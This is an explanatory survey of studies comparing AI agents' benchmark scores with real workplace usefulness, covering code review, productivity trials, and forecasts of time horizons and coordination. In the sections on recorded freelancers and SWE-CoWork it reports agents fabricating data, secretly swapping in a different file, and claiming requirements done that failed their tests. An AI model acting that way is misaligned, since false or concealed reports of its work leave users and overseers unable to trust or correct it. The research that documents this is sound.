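In a real project, the people who own the work decide whether they can use what an agent produced, and unlike the grader in a simulated office, they have to maintain it or answer for it afterwards. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers had agents' work judged by standards like these, or measured how people's own work changed once they had agents. Most of these studies, like most of the benchmarks, are about software.

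### Code that passes the tests

Contributors to a shared software project submit each change as a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers review before merging it into the main version. SWE-bench replaces this review with automatic tests. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed all of the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read 15 of its pull requests and found none that a maintainer could have merged unchanged.

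Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. One also got the core function wrong, which the maintainers' tests had missed. METR estimated that fixing each of the four would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time a maintainer needed for a whole task. This figure is very rough, because it covers only four cases and researchers rather than maintainers guessed the times. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict standards, so a smaller project might have accepted some of the code.

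For a larger study in March, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose tasks people have checked. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests written by five models, and 265 of these pull requests had passed the automatic tests. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the code.

Maintainers sometimes disagree about human work too. METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' merge rates were still 24 percentage points lower on average than their scores on the automatic tests. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests.

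METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, the most common fault in the 2025 study, and this favoured the agents. But the maintainers may have recognized some of the human changes, which would have raised the 68% and made the agents look worse by comparison. The changes were also small, about 17 lines on average in the human versions, so the result is weak evidence about larger jobs.

METR's results are not good evidence that newer models are getting further from what maintainers want. The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments seemed to widen by about 10 points a year across all the models, but when METR kept only those that had led the field at their release, the estimate fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

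Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but valid solution. METR found little of this in its sample. Maintainers looked at code that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid solution for only one of them.

OpenAI also explains that the problem description, the final code and the tests don't always fit together because the issues and code changes come from long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. A benchmark builder who collects these issues and changes therefore gets the results of people's articulation work without the conversation that produced them.

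### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI, tests models on tasks its staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Staff grade the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in October 2026, each meeting 65% of the grading criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back any of this work if an employee had submitted it.

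Three weeks later, Hong (2026) reported on six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from a collection of benchmarks.

When a model scores 65%, a person may still have more than 35% of the work left. As Hong and colleagues point out, models may meet the easier criteria first, and somebody still has to find each mistake before fixing it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. A reader would have had to check the experiment's set-up to find the error.

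In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's charts but produced a cluttered one, while an Epoch designer produced a simple one. The designers may have tacit knowledge of what to leave out that the examples don't convey. The model may also just have designed the chart poorly.

Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch now partly automates this step of one task and has removed it from the test. This is a sensible way to keep a test useful, but the average score then covers only work that Epoch has not yet automated. The score could stay at 65% for years while AI took over more and more of what the staff used to do.

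### People and agents recorded at the same tasks

Epoch's graders judge finished work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and agents do the work. The researchers recorded 48 hired freelancers, three for each task, and four agents doing the same 16 tasks, which included checking attendance data and designing a logo. For the freelancers, they logged every click and keystroke along with screenshots. A language model then grouped the recorded actions into steps, such as formatting a spreadsheet, so that the researchers could match a person's steps with an agent's.

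The agents wrote programs for almost everything, including the design work, which people did by eye in ordinary applications. The agents took at least 88% less time than people and cost at least 90% less, but their work was worse, and they sometimes concealed this. Some made up data to deliver something plausible. Others couldn't read a file the user had supplied, so they found and used a different one.

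An employee who couldn't open a file would normally tell whoever sent it. The agent didn't, and the person who received the result would have had no reason to suspect that it was based on the wrong file.

The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of OpenHands, which ran GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. All are from 2025 or earlier, so their speed and error rates are a poor guide to current agents. But newer models also make false reports. In SWE-CoWork, Claude Opus 5.5 said it had completed hundreds of requirements that failed their tests.

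Wang and colleagues estimate that their tasks represent 71.9% of the daily activities in 287 occupations that use computers. This figure depends on the O\*NET database, which probably understates coordination, and the five skills they chose (data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design) don't include dealing with other people. If a freelancer phoned someone for advice, the recording software would have captured only a pause in the typing, much as Suchman's photocopier couldn't detect what its users said. Freelancers also have few people to consult when they are doing a test task for researchers.

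### Telling poor work from poor coordination

Most rejected pull requests and charts have a simpler explanation than an inability to cope with real organizations. One way to sort these failures is to ask whether the agent could have avoided the mistake with the materials it already had, or whether it needed information, a decision or a reaction from somebody else.

| What went wrong | Study | Did the agent need somebody else? | Kind of failure |
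|---|---|---|---|
| Code came without adequate tests or documentation | METR, 2025 | No, the projects' public files show what they expect | Quality |
| A change broke other parts of the program | METR, 2026 | Usually not, because the agent had the other code | Quality |
| A maintainer wanted working code in a different style | METR, 2026 | Sometimes, if the convention was unwritten | Mixed |
| An experiment cut off many of the answers | Hong and colleagues | No, it could have checked the failed runs | Quality |
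| A chart was too cluttered for Epoch | Hong and colleagues | Possibly, since a designer's comments might have helped | Mixed |
| An agent replaced a file it couldn't read | Wang and colleagues | Yes, it should have told the person who sent the file | Coordination |

In 2025, METR's researchers read all 18 tasks and concluded that none required private knowledge, because both projects communicate in public. An agent that left out the documentation could have looked at how the rest of the project documents its functions, without having to persuade anyone or find out whom to ask.

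The 2026 rejections are harder to interpret because each agent had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their code after a maintainer comments on it. In a real project, some of these rejections would have started a discussion. METR says it isn't claiming that the agents are unable to pass review, and suggests that future studies compare how long people and agents take to reach a finished change. Such a study would show how well agents use a reviewer's comments, which is part of coordination, as well as how good their first version was.

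These studies mostly show that automatic scores overstate the technical quality of agents' work. They provide much less evidence about how agents handle organizational difficulty, because the researchers mostly chose tasks that an agent could do alone. METR's 24-point gap therefore doesn't measure how much the need for coordination reduces agents' performance, and a forecaster who used it would still have to allow separately for missing information and approvals.

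The two kinds of failure affect each other, because poor work by an agent creates coordination work for a person. If an agent's pull request has no tests, a maintainer has to write them, ask for them or decide to do without, and each of these takes time planned for other work.

### Timing developers with and without AI

One way to measure that extra work is to time people on whole tasks, including everything they do to get usable results from the AI. METR did this in a randomized trial between February and June 2025, in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI on some tasks and without it on others. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The slowdown surprised METR and many others because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR now finds it slightly less surprising,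 given the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers.

The result of METR's first trial is out of date and isn't a finding about current tools. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that developers who had also been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

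Even these estimates are probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR says others held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered. Refusing to work without AI suggests that developers find it valuable, but it doesn't show how much time they save, because participants in the first trial misjudged their own speed.

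Another problem in the second trial was that some developers had several agents working at once, so METR could no longer tell how long they had spent on each task. A developer might brief one agent, read another's output and notice that a third is stuck, all within a few minutes. This is scheduling and monitoring, which Gerson and Star list as components of articulation work. If a firm recorded only one task per developer at a time, its records would be about as inaccurate as the print shop's.

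A pilot from November 2026 avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for training a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. METR had to give up some realism for this, because everyone got the same prepared task, whereas the developers in the first trial worked on projects they knew and would have to keep maintaining.

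### Telling an agent what a colleague would know

Timing studies measure how long the extra work takes, but not what it consists of. Larsen-Ledet (2026), in *Generative AI at Work*, focuses on briefing and divides what people tell an AI into two kinds. *Mundane articulation* only makes the output fit the person and the situation. It covers details a coworker would already know, such as that slides should follow the institution's template, or that "article" means an academic paper and not a news story. *Productive articulation* also improves the person's own understanding of the work, as when someone explains a problem to a colleague and thinks of the solution before the colleague replies.

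In the merger example, telling the agent which folder has the current handbook would be mundane, especially if the employee had to keep repeating it. But explaining which document to follow when two disagree could be productive, because the employee might realize that nobody at the firm has decided.

Larsen-Ledet argues that AI won't become a real asset in the workplace unless it reduces mundane work. Storing facts about each employee may not be enough to do this, as one of Larsen-Ledet's examples shows. A quality inspector who also chairs the employee welfare committee asks an AI for an email summarizing complaints about test equipment. The right email depends on which role the inspector is writing in and who will read it. A stored job title wouldn't settle this and could make the AI guess wrong.

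The paper is conceptual and includes no fieldwork, so it doesn't measure how much briefing people do or what share of it is mundane. Larsen-Ledet leaves open whether the two kinds are separate categories or ends of a scale, and suggests diary studies to find out. It is also unclear how much information about themselves people want such a system to have. This would probably have mattered to the printers whose department inspected their records every month.

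Still, the distinction helps in interpreting benchmark results, because the person who writes a benchmark prompt does both kinds of articulation in advance and nobody counts the time. If an agent needs 300 words of instructions to do a task well, an employer would want to know how long those instructions took to write and whether writing them was useful in itself.

### Checking more work than before

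After the briefing, someone has to check the result. Wang and colleagues let freelancers use any tools they liked, and about a quarter of the recorded activities involved AI. Freelancers who used AI within their usual way of working were 24.3% more efficient. Those who handed whole pieces of work to AI were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to verify and debug the output. But the freelancers chose how to use AI, so those who delegated more may have differed in other ways, and the tools date from 2025.

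The freelancers checked their own AI's work, but in a firm a colleague often checks it. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) follow 718 firms through 300 million recorded events, including code changes, task tickets and calendar entries. Firms adopted AI at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that didn't yet. Both coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output. With agents, code reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments.

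This is the best evidence here of coordination work that agents create, since it covers many firms and measures what happens after the code is written. It also fits METR's finding that much code that passes tests isn't ready to merge. But a count of comments mixes quality with coordination, because a reviewer may be pointing out a bug or asking why the change is necessary. Someone who submits agent-written code might struggle to answer the second kind of comment.

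*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared the work of 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but they changed in the same way for 228 developers in repositories without agents, so the agents were probably not the cause. The study therefore found no evidence for the popular worry that agents make people careless about checking.

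The two studies cover different developers and use different measures, which may be why one finds slower reviews with agents and the other finds no effect. Some volunteer maintainers may read each change less closely when a large number arrive, while a firm's staff have to answer for what they approve. Neither study tests this explanation.

Awan does attribute one large change to agents, a 76.8% increase in the length of pull request descriptions. Developers also did somewhat more testing. The longer descriptions could mean that authors now give reviewers more of the context they need, or that agents write the descriptions and reviewers have more to read. Word counts can't distinguish between these explanations, so someone would have to ask the reviewers.

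### Work that no longer goes to a colleague

Agents can also remove coordination. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarizes a survey of 1,106 employed US adults in which one in five said AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor. For that work, they no longer have to find someone with time, explain the job and wait. But they do have to brief the AI and check its work, and the survey result doesn't show which arrangement takes longer.

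When an agent removes a handoff between two people, they may also lose a chance to share what they know. A contractor asked for a table of service dates might mention that the last merger had the same problem, much as Orr's technicians passed on stories about odd faults. An employee who gives the job to an agent instead never has that conversation with the contractor. None of these studies measures this loss, and it could be small.

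### Whose projects researchers get to see

The strongest evidence that coordination need not hold agents back comes from Anthropic, which makes them. It reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling. METR's own studies of merged code also give reason to question the assumption about quality more than any other, although they tested older models on other people's projects.

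METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If reviews and approvals were about to halt the work, the interviews should have given some sign of it.

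However, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and much of the rest came from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic is also an unusually favourable place to use agents. Its staff know the models well, and if an agent keeps making the same mistake, they can tell the people who train it, which staff at a hospital or a benefits office can't do. The nurses at Duke had to adapt their routines to Sepsis Watch, even though it was a single program that did one thing.

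The open-source projects in METR's studies discuss everything in public and write down their standards, so an agent can look up much of what it would have to ask about elsewhere. But the projects are also strict about what they accept, so it is hard to say whether an ordinary company would find the same agent more useful or less.

Models also change faster than researchers can study them. The newest model in METR's merge study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Epoch's two reports came out three weeks apart and cover different versions of the leading models. An ethnographer who spent eight months with one team, as Gkeredakis did, would probably see it change models several times. The errors from the first month might be gone by the last, but the ethnographer could still record who checked the agents' work and what they stopped doing to make time for it.

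## Forecasts drawn from benchmark trends

Forecasters extend benchmark trends to predict what future agents will be able to do, because those agents can't be tested yet. Most of these trends come from tests in which the agent has no colleagues, yet some forecasters use them to predict when AI will take over whole jobs. How much this misleads them depends on whether agents improve at coordination as fast as at everything else.

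### From a doubling time to a date

To extrapolate time horizons, a forecaster needs the current horizon H, a target horizon T and a doubling time D in months. If D stays constant, agents reach the target after D × log₂(T / H) months.

The usual target in these forecasts is 167 hours, a month of full-time work. In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa stands by the long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months, which would bring agents to that target in 2030. *METR Time Horizons* estimates a doubling time of about 3.5 months from newer models, but warns that the faster growth may partly reflect METR's choice of coding tasks, which AI companies concentrate on.

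METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, at 16 hours or more. From 16 hours, a month of work is 3.4 doublings away:

| Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 24 months | Spring 2028 |
| 4.3 months | 15 months | Mid-2027 |
| 3.5 months | 12 months | Spring 2027 |

The starting point is also uncertain. METR's interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, so with a doubling time of 4.3 months, the forecast ranges from 7 to 18 months.

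This forecast is about tasks like METR's. Treating a 167-hour task as a month of employment turns it into a forecast about jobs. Kwa and colleagues made their prediction conditional on the results generalizing to real software tasks, a condition that gets harder to meet as horizons grow. A METR researcher, replying to the blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, points out that most tasks that take people 16 hours or more are not fully self-contained. The human resources employee in the merger example might work for a month without having a 167-hour task, because the month consists of many short pieces of work that depend on other people's replies.

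### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, tries to forecast when AI will replace people in a particular job. Its AI Futures Model simulates how computing power, better algorithms and research done by AI speed each other up. One of its milestones is the *automated coder*, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

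The first version of the model used METR's time horizons to estimate when this milestone would arrive. The forecasters had to choose a horizon long enough to replace an engineer, which meant using test tasks as a stand-in for a job. They now say it's unclear whether any finite horizon would be long enough. The date also depended heavily on whether each doubling takes less time than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), another note by Kwa, reports that this parameter could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

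In August 2026 the forecasters added two other ways to estimate the milestone's date, based on AI companies' revenue and on *uplift*, or how many times faster engineers at those companies work with AI. They trust uplift most. In a simplified version, they extrapolate uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. One forecaster's central estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling of the excess over 1 every 5 months. The excess would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028.

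Uplift is a better basis than time horizons for forecasts about jobs, because engineers experience it at work. If an agent writes the code in an hour and the review takes two days, the engineer doesn't become much faster. But uplift estimates depend a lot on self-reports, and developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed. The model also assumes that AI can automate every coding task at some level of capability, since the share it can automate follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105% by default.

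In the latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a *superhuman AI researcher* roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They all expect this in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows AI development. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

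Their biggest source was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They infer from it that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast in August gave less than a 4% chance of this happening by November. When they kept only the simulated futures that match this speed-up, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

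These methods agree fairly closely, but several use evidence from the same company, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The prediction about all white-collar work goes furthest beyond the evidence. Speeding up research at an AI company shows little about how an agent would get a benefits administrator and a former employee to agree on a date.

Kwa's simpler model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. It predicts 99% automation of AI research in 2032. Kwa says one of the two main uncertainties is how AI's capability relates to the share of real tasks it can automate. He suggests that forecasters who use time horizons might correct for the difference between horizons on benchmarks and horizons on real tasks.

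### If coordination is a constant handicap

The simplest such correction is a constant. Suppose that having to coordinate divides an agent's horizon by a factor k. With k = 10, an agent with a 20-hour horizon on test tasks has a 2-hour horizon at work. Both horizons double at the same rate, so the agent reaches any given target log₂(k) doublings later than the benchmark trend implies:

| Factor k | Doublings lost | Delay if horizons double every 4.3 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
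|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 10 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 14 months | 23 months |
| 18 | 4.2 | 18 months | 29 months |
| 100 | 6.6 | 29 months | 47 months |

If horizons keep doubling this quickly, even someone who thinks benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do at work by a factor of 100 should push the forecast back by less than two and a half years.

Some handicaps in METR's data stayed roughly constant as models improved. Time horizons for visual computer use started far below those for software tasks but grew about as fast, and success rates improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks. Neither comparison involves working with colleagues, so they show only that a large handicap can stay constant.

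No study has measured k for coordination. The factors of 5 and 18 in the table are how many times longer METR's contractors took than maintainers on the same issues, and the difference reflects missing context more than dealing with people. Coordination also doesn't account for the whole gap between benchmarks and work, since GPT-6 Astra still failed about a fifth of SWE-CoWork's tests when it had the full requirements.

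### If agents learn to coordinate more slowly

If horizons for work with other people grow more slowly than benchmark horizons, the delay is longer for more distant targets. Suppose the benchmark horizon is 16 hours and doubles every 4.3 months, while the horizon for work with other people is 1.6 hours and doubles every 7 months. Agents would then reach a month of work 32 months later than the benchmark trend implies, compared with 14 months later if both horizons doubled every 4.3 months. For a year of work (2,000 hours), the delay would be 42 months.

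In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap is widening between the horizons that benchmarks imply for AI models and the tasks that agents using the same models complete inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If these ratios were constant, the internal horizons would lag the benchmark horizons by about 22 or 23 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

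This evidence is relevant because it comes from real work, but it has several weaknesses. Naam didn't have METR measurements for these models and estimated their horizons from Epoch's Capabilities Index, so an error in the conversion would look like a gap. Four months is also a short period, and some of the tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

The tasks probably changed as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers are giving agents increasingly complex work. If the two-hour tasks in October were harder for an agent than the two-hour tasks in June, the internal horizon could stay the same while the agents improved.

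It is also unclear how much of the gap has to do with other people. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two to four hours, compared with the 11.3 hours METR measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, counting cheating as failure. But the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Both are technical work at the same company, so much of the variation probably comes from the work itself.

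There is still a good reason to expect slower progress on coordination. AI companies train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries a task many times and learns from a score. This works best when a program can check the result at once. Epoch AI finds that AI progress has clearly accelerated on several measures, but says it may have accelerated less on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Coordination can be hard to verify because a colleague's loss of trust in an agent may not be apparent for weeks.

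However, most results from tests with simulated colleagues suggest that agents are getting better at coordination. The pass rate of OpenAI's models on CoworkerBench more than tripled in about seven months, and newer models' performance fell less than that of older ones when Hsu and Lu divided the tools among six colleagues. Companies can also use simulations to train agents on coordination, or at least the parts a grader can check.

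### If some coordination doesn't follow capability

Some coordination skills may hardly improve as models become more capable. If so, benchmark trends can't predict when agents will master them, even with a correction factor. The most likely example so far is keeping confidences. Scores for it on CoworkerBench correlated at only 0.30 with Epoch's index, though few checks tested it.

Permission is a clearer example. If the firm in the merger example requires a manager to approve every disputed date, a better agent still has to wait for the manager. The firm can change the rule, perhaps because it has come to trust agents, but when it does so depends on the firm, its lawyers and its insurers. A forecaster would need evidence about them as well as about AI.

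In Kwa's simpler model, automating a share f of the work makes people 1 / (1 − f) times as productive. If approvals took up 10% of an engineer's time and nobody automated or shortened them, the engineer could become at most 10 times as productive, half the uplift that the forecaster quoted earlier required for an automated coder.

A single number for coordination would hide differences among its parts, which may well change at different rates. Agents could get better at finding out who knows something as fast as they get better at programming, but improve more slowly at persuading a reluctant colleague. Their right to sign a document might not change at all.

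### Reliability over many steps

Time horizons usually describe 50% success, but many jobs require every step in a long series to go right. Suppose an agent has to work out service dates for 50 employees. If it gets each date right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 50 right with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. To get the whole list right 99% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.98% on each date.

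Errors are often not independent, so two agents with the same 98% accuracy per date can complete very different shares of their lists. One agent might misread the merger agreement once in every 50 lists, get all 50 dates on that list wrong, and make no other mistakes. It would complete 98% of lists. Another agent might get a date wrong only when the employee once took a career break. If each list of 50 includes one such employee, this agent never completes a list.

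Real agents seem to be somewhere in between, since their failures on METR's suite and on CoworkerBench cluster in particular tasks, but not completely.

An agent can also catch its errors. If it finds and fixes half of them before they cause harm, its effective rate per step rises from 98% to 99%, and it gets all 50 steps right 61% of the time. If it catches nine in ten, it gets all 50 right 90% of the time. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools.

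Errors in dealing with people are harder to catch in time. When a program crashes, the agent can see that something is wrong, whereas an advertiser who receives an unauthorized offer may reply with thanks. Suppose 45 of the 50 steps are technical and the agent catches nine in ten of its errors there, but the other five are messages that it can't take back. It would then complete the whole job 83% of the time, and the five messages would cause slightly more than half of the failures. On a test without those messages, it would succeed about 91% of the time.

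Colleagues also catch errors. A benefits administrator, for example, may notice that an employee's service date is earlier than their date of birth. A test without colleagues leaves out both this help and the difficulty of coordinating with them, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

Employers would often like to know how long a task an agent can complete 99% of the time. METR (2026) gives a formula for the horizon at any success rate p, which follows from its logistic curve (with natural logarithms):

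horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If the slope (β) is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is 1/99 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. If the slope is slightly lower, so that the 80% horizon is a sixth of the 50% horizon, which is also within the range in METR's 2025 paper, the same agent's 99% horizon is about 2.5 minutes, roughly a quarter as long.

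The curve is also least trustworthy at that end. It has only two parameters, so it can't fit an agent's results on easy and hard tasks separately. Kwa notes that doing better on hard tasks can therefore lower an agent's 80% horizon.

Evaluators could avoid the formula by measuring 99% success directly, but they don't have enough tasks. An agent whose true success rate is below 99% has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 different tasks in a row, which helps explain why Kwa asks for about 300 tasks in each range of lengths. METR's suite has 228 tasks in total. According to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, 82 of them take people less than four minutes, and an agent with a true success rate of only 97% would pass all 82 about 8% of the time. Repeating the same tasks doesn't solve this, because the agent may fail on unusual tasks that the suite doesn't include.

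METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, since the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, predicts a much wider gap between levels of reliability. It expects that by the end of 2026 agents will have 50% horizons of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but 90% horizons of only hours or days. Under METR's formula with a slope of 1, the 90% horizon would be a ninth of the 50% horizon. If Redwood is right, the trend in 50% horizons is a poor guide to work in which colleagues act on whatever the agent sends them.

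### Difficulty and autonomy

A long horizon doesn't necessarily mean a long period of unsupervised work, though forecasters sometimes treat it as one. The service dates might take a person two hours of work. An agent might do its share in ten minutes and then wait three days for the consultant. This is still a two-hour task on METR's scale, even though the agent has been running for three days, and the horizon doesn't measure whether anyone had to step in during that time.

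In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still direct its work. They set the research priorities, decide which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it says would also work under human supervision.

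Forecasting autonomy would require records of how often people intervene, which decisions they leave to the agent, and how much damage its mistakes do before anyone notices them. These measures could change quickly or slowly for reasons unrelated to the horizon. For example, a firm might let a modest agent answer routine mail without supervision but never let a much better one promise an advertiser a slot.

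### Epoch AI's ten-minute puzzle

In 2025, when the best agents had horizons of about an hour, Epoch AI's essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?* asked why people still write their own emails, most of which take much less than an hour. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do.)

One of its answers is that horizons depend on the kind of task. If METR had used chess, a similar analysis would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. Another answer is that horizons depend on the reliability required, since a 50% horizon of an hour implied a 99% horizon of less than a minute.

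The last answer concerns how tasks are bundled together. The essay goes through emails its author received. To answer one about a possible job, an AI would have to know whether the author was interested and when they were free. To follow up on a project, it would have to know what two people had said in an earlier conversation. Giving an AI access to a calendar is easy, but recording people's conversations raises privacy and security problems. Such emails are thus hard to automate largely because they depend on the unwritten context that the field studies describe.

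The essay considers the objection that people aren't fully reliable either, since METR's contractors completed only about half of the hour-long tasks. It answers that many of them failed for reasons that don't apply to AI, such as boredom or pay that made it worthwhile to give up early and start another task. This seems right for METR's tasks, but it doesn't show how often people make mistakes in their ordinary email.

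METR later found similar growth in other domains, which partly answers the objection about the kind of task. Short horizons for office work in 2025 might therefore have meant a delay of a year or two, and they don't show that agents can't learn the work.

Part of the puzzle also comes from comparing times for different people. The email takes ten minutes for someone who knows the sender and the project, but METR's scale uses the time a newcomer would need. If newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long on email too, a ten-minute email is a task of roughly one to three hours on that scale, and we should expect agents with hour-long horizons to fail at it often.

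Horizons have grown since then. By the essay's arithmetic, an agent that now has a 16-hour horizon on software tasks has a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. Agents can also read a user's mail and calendar, as they do in AutoBuddy. The argument about bundled tasks holds up better than the one about reliability, because a more capable model still has no access to what two people agreed over lunch if neither wrote it down.

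### Reasons the forecasts may be too slow

Forecasts about jobs are too early if they leave out coordination, but recent forecasts that extrapolated benchmark trends have tended to be too late. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. The record was then about five hours. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra already considered the prediction much too conservative. The AI Futures Project's surprise in November was also that progress was faster than expected. These forecasts were about software and AI research, so their errors don't show that agents are improving faster than expected at office work. But a forecaster who adds a delay for coordination should add it to an up-to-date trend.

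Published evidence also covers older agents than the ones people use. METR can't test every release, so it warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. The newest model in METR's study of merged code is a year old. If horizons double every 4.3 months, a model that old has about a seventh of the current horizon.

The human timings are harder to classify. They come from newcomers, so they make agents look closer to replacing experienced staff than they are. But the agents lacked the context too. Dividing an agent's horizon by 5 or 18 accounts for an employee's years of experience with the project, but not for what the agent could learn if a firm let it read the project's whole history. The correction is therefore probably too large for an agent that has worked with the same records for months.

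Scores also tend to rise fast once a skill has a test. METR and Epoch AI developed MirrorCode, a set of very long programming tasks in which an agent rebuilds existing software. A METR researcher says models had partly saturated the benchmark before it was finished. CoworkerBench's scores have risen quickly as well. A forecaster who treats a low first score on a coordination test as a lasting limit will therefore probably be wrong.

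Some of these gains may not carry over to jobs. Kwa points out that anything a program can grade can also be used for training, so agents may improve faster at graded tasks than at the work those tasks represent. Researchers could check this for coordination by tracking successive models in both a simulated office and a real one to see whether results improve together.

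## Arguments from economics and organization theory about automation

Tests with simulated colleagues measure whether an agent can fit into an existing workplace, but a firm could also change the workplace. If the firm in the merger example kept every employment record in one system that an agent could read, nobody would have to phone the benefits administrator for them. Economists disagree about how much coordination work firms can eliminate this way. The more of it firms can eliminate, the less it matters that benchmarks leave it out.

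### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, argues in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* that employers pay for jobs, which are bundles of tasks. When AI can do one of the tasks, the effect on the job depends on the cost of separating that task from the rest. In a *weak bundle*, separation is cheap, so AI takes over the task and the job shrinks. In a *strong bundle*, separation is expensive, so a person keeps the whole job and uses AI for parts of it. Coy, in *May Your Job Be Messy*, describes this as Ronald Coase's theory of why firms exist, applied to a single job.

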